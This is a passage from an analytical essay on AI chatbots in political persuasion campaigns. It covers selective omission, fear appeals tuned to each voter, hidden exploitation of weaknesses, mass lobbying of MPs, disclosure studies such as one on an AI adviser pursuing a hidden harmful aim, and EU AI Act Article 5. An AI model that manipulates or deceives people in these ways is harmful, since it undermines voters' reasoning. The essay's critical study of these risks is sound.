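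A campaign could run this test on its chatbot. Nobody knows whether the treaty would work, so the test would need questions with known but unfamiliar answers, such as whether some old arms agreement reduced stockpiles. The campaign would tell the chatbot to argue for the right answer with half the participants and for the wrong answer with the other half. Suppose the chatbot convinces 60% of people when it argues for the right answer and 55% when it argues for the wrong one. Someone who started at even odds and knew only that the chatbot had convinced them should then be about 52% confident that its answer is right. If the figures were 60% and 20%, they should be 75% confident.

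The experiments on AI persuasion give some reason to expect a poor result, because people who read false claims were as likely as those who read true ones to feel they had learned a lot. But nobody seems to have run the test in this form.

Almost any persuasive technique could help someone argue for a false conclusion, so the useful question is whether it helps them as much as it helps someone arguing for a true one. A technique that does isn't necessarily manipulative. Clear prose and good manners help liars as much as honest people, and there is nothing wrong with either. But a campaigner who relies on such techniques can't treat her success as evidence that she is right, and she needs something else in the conversation that favours the truth, such as an opponent who can answer.

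A campaign's chatbot also doesn't meet all of Alexander's conditions for a worthwhile debate. Both people should have chosen to take part, respect each other, stick to the subject and be able to look things up, and each should accept that the other might change their mind. He admits that such debates don't scale. AI could change that, because a chatbot can be patient and polite with a million people at once. But if the campaign instructs it to win support for the treaty, nothing the voter says can change its position. The campaign could partly fix this by having the chatbot concede good points and by reading the objections the chatbot couldn't answer.

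### What changes for each technique

Selective emphasis is much harder to excuse when a chatbot does the persuading. A human campaigner may not know about a fact that weakens her case, may not realise that her listener would care about it, or may have only 30 seconds. A chatbot that makes 25 claims in a conversation could include three that weaken the campaign's case. The campaign can also ask the model beforehand which omitted facts a careful voter would most want to know. If the model lists the reduced safeguards in the Hugging Face incident and the chatbot still never mentions them, the campaign has met most of Breakey's conditions for rational manipulation.

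Having to leave out most facts doesn't excuse a chatbot's choice of which ones to omit, any more than it excuses a human campaigner's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man on a crowded underground train who uses the crush to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. He could have avoided that bump, even though some bumping was inevitable.

Unlike a film, a chatbot can adjust how strongly it appeals to fear for each person it talks to. It can ask a voter how large he thinks the risk is, as a campaigner could in conversation, and tell him if he has become more worried than its developers are. This could make an AI's fear appeals fairer than a film's.

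A system rewarded for signatures would keep frightening a viewer for as long as fear made him more likely to sign. It would probably frighten anxious people the most, because they respond to fear. Human campaigners can say they didn't know how a viewer would react, but that excuse isn't available when a system measures the reaction after every message. Any fear such a campaign creates beyond what the evidence supports is therefore deliberate manipulation.

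Tailoring is acceptable when the chatbot responds to what the voter has told it. The new danger is that a system might find weaknesses that nobody knows about, including the voter. In the earlier example of three letters, the campaigner at least knew that the pharmacist had panic attacks. Suppose a model learns from millions of conversations that people who write short messages late at night tend to agree with whatever they read last. It starts saving its weakest argument for the end of conversations with them. A voter can't guard against this habit because he doesn't know he has it, and the campaigner may not know the system is using it.

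The philosopher Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as deceiving people or playing on their supposed weaknesses, which fits this case except that no human formed a belief about the voter's weaknesses. Klenk's account fits better, because the system chose the order of its arguments for its effect and not for any reason it could sensibly give the voter. So far, personal information has added little to AI's persuasive effect, so this case is a warning about what such systems could learn to do, and they are not known to do it now.

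For officials, the main change is how many private conversations a campaign can have. ControlAI's small team took about a year and a half to hold around 160 meetings with British parliamentarians. An AI system could correspond with all 650 MPs in one afternoon and give each a different reason to support the treaty. Tailoring messages this way is just efficient lobbying if the campaign would be willing to publish everything it sent, but it is deceptive if the messages contradict one another.

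Some statements are misleading only because of the scale of the campaign. The system might tell each member, "Dozens of your colleagues are considering this," which would be true only because the system had written to them all that morning. A member would take it as a sign that others had independently found the proposal worth considering.

A campaign could also influence the official only through the people around her. Rudinow describes a man who pretends to be suicidal so that a police officer will take him to a psychiatric ward. The psychiatrist isn't fooled, but the hospital's rules force her to admit him anyway. An AI campaign might likewise persuade a legislator's staff, her local party and the editor of her local paper, until she could no longer oppose the treaty, whatever she thought of it. This would be ordinary political organising if the campaign persuaded each of them fairly and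 openly, but if it misled them, she would, like the psychiatrist, be forced to act on other people's false beliefs.

### Disclosure and other safeguards

Telling people that they are dealing with an AI is the simplest safeguard, but it does little to make a message less persuasive. In 2025 Isabel Gallegos and colleagues gave about 1,600 Americans AI-written messages on policies such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some readers that an AI had written the message and others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how much readers' opinions changed.

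This needn't mean that the readers were careless, because "an AI wrote this" is no more a reason to reject an argument than "a woman wrote this" is. An AI label still matters in a conversation, where people might otherwise think they had made a friend, but they won't learn from it what to look out for.

More specific warnings work better. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked an AI for advice while it pursued a harmful hidden aim. Some used an interface that marked manipulative passages as they appeared, named the tactic, and explained what the AI might be trying to achieve. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the hidden aim than the beliefs of people without the interface, and they considered the AI less ethical and less reliable.

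While designing the tool, Smith and colleagues interviewed 12 people who had tried an early version. The short labels under each message helped most. One participant had felt that the chatbot "was trying to push me, but I didn't know how". Hardly anyone used the detailed side panel, which people found overwhelming.

The result is impressive, but the adviser really was manipulative and the researchers had set its aim. It isn't clear how well such a tool would work on someone else's chatbot, or how much harm it would do by wrongly flagging an honest one. For instance, a warning that ChatGPT was biased made the chatbot less persuasive even though it was arguing against a misconception. Smith and colleagues also cite research in which disclosure backfired, for example by making people feel more pressure to follow advice they distrusted.

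Tarsney would go further and require "extreme transparency", under which anyone who publishes AI-generated content would have to reveal the exact model, the prompt and the full unedited output. Voters could then see that a chatbot was instructed to win their support. If the rule also covered drafts that the system rejected, they could also find out if it had written an answer to their question but sent something else. Few voters would check, but journalists and the campaign's opponents might.

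Transparency still leaves voters to protect themselves. Klenk similarly objects to defining manipulation as hidden influence, because that definition encourages people to tell potential victims to be more alert when they should be regulating the manipulator. This is a good reason to put some of the burden of protection on campaigns.

A rule requiring campaign chatbots to present counterarguments would directly address selective emphasis, but a skilled persuader can choose weak objections and refute them. It would be better to let opponents write the objections, or to use what Tarsney calls defensive systems, separate AI programs that add missing context to what the chatbot says. Voters could also question the chatbot themselves. Tarsney discusses a proposal that users ask questions such as whether an impartial auditor would call the chatbot's last statement misleading. He thinks this is useful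 but not enough, since people may not think to ask, and a capable system could discourage them from asking or give an answer that is misleading without being false.

AI's persuasiveness doesn't seem to depend on false claims, so an honest campaign should lose little by fact-checking its chatbot, and the checks won't make the chatbot much less persuasive. All 25 of the favourable facts in the earlier example would pass.

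Limits on personal data would stop a campaign from buying the pharmacist's search history, but they wouldn't stop a system from noticing a weakness during the conversation. To prevent that, a rule would have to restrict what the system may optimise, for instance by forbidding campaigns to train chatbots only to win signatures or change opinions. None of these safeguards would stop a fair campaign from drowning out everyone else.

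### What Article 5 of the EU AI Act forbids

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI, and two of its bans could affect persuasion. One covers systems that use subliminal techniques or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The other covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or their social or economic situation.

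Using such a technique isn't enough to break the law. Under the ban on manipulative techniques, all of the following must also be true:

- The system's objective or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, they make a decision that they wouldn't otherwise have made.
- This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

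The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities also requires a material distortion of behaviour and actual or likely significant harm.

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm, the wrong of undermining somebody's reasoning, from outcome harm, the bad results that follow. Article 5 depends mainly on outcomes. Suppose a chatbot deceives the voter about the Hugging Face incident and he signs a petition for the treaty, losing a minute of his time. The chatbot has manipulated him by almost any definition, but it hasn't broken Article 5 unless his signing the petition leads to some significant harm.

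The midnight letter is more likely to be illegal if an AI system picks its target and timing. The letter could cause a serious panic attack, and a court might treat a panic disorder as a disability. A chatbot that frightened a man into giving his savings to the campaign might also cause significant harm. But most campaigns ask only for a signature, a vote or an email, and it is hard to show that any one of these did much damage. Akbulut and colleagues point out that harms too small to matter to one person may add up across a society. It is unclear whether a court would count them together.

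Article 5 would therefore cover the cruellest uses of AI in a campaign but probably not the most common ones. One reason to keep its harm requirement is that without it, a law against political manipulation would have officials deciding which arguments are fair, and a government could use it against campaigners it disliked. Rules on disclosure and data avoid most of that danger, because officials don't have to judge a campaign's opinions to check whether it published its prompt.

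### Manipulation in an emergency

Showing that a technique is manipulative doesn't settle whether a campaign could be justified in using it. Someone who thinks AI may soon kill everyone could accept every criticism in this section and still argue that a little manipulation is justified if it helps prevent that.

We should take the reply seriously, since few philosophers think manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences. If a catastrophe were months away, honest persuasion had failed, and a manipulative message would get the treaty signed, it would be hard to insist that the campaign let everyone die rather than manipulate people. The campaign might add that its opponents were already using manipulative chatbots and would win unless it did the same.

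Even when manipulation is justified on balance, it is better to use an honest method if one would work. Highly skilled AI weakens the excuse that no honest method was available, because it should also be highly skilled at honest persuasion. A human campaigner might claim that she had only one evening with a voter and no other way to reach him, but a system that can talk to every voter for as long as he likes, answer all his questions and supply as many true facts as he wants could rarely make that claim.

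The excuse is also what Alexander calls a symmetric weapon, one that works equally well whichever side is right. A campaigner on the other side may sincerely believe that a treaty would let a hostile country build superintelligence first, and that this is the real emergency. If the first campaigner's estimate of the danger justifies manipulating the voter, so does her opponent's, and the voter will hear from two superhuman persuaders who both feel entitled to mislead him.
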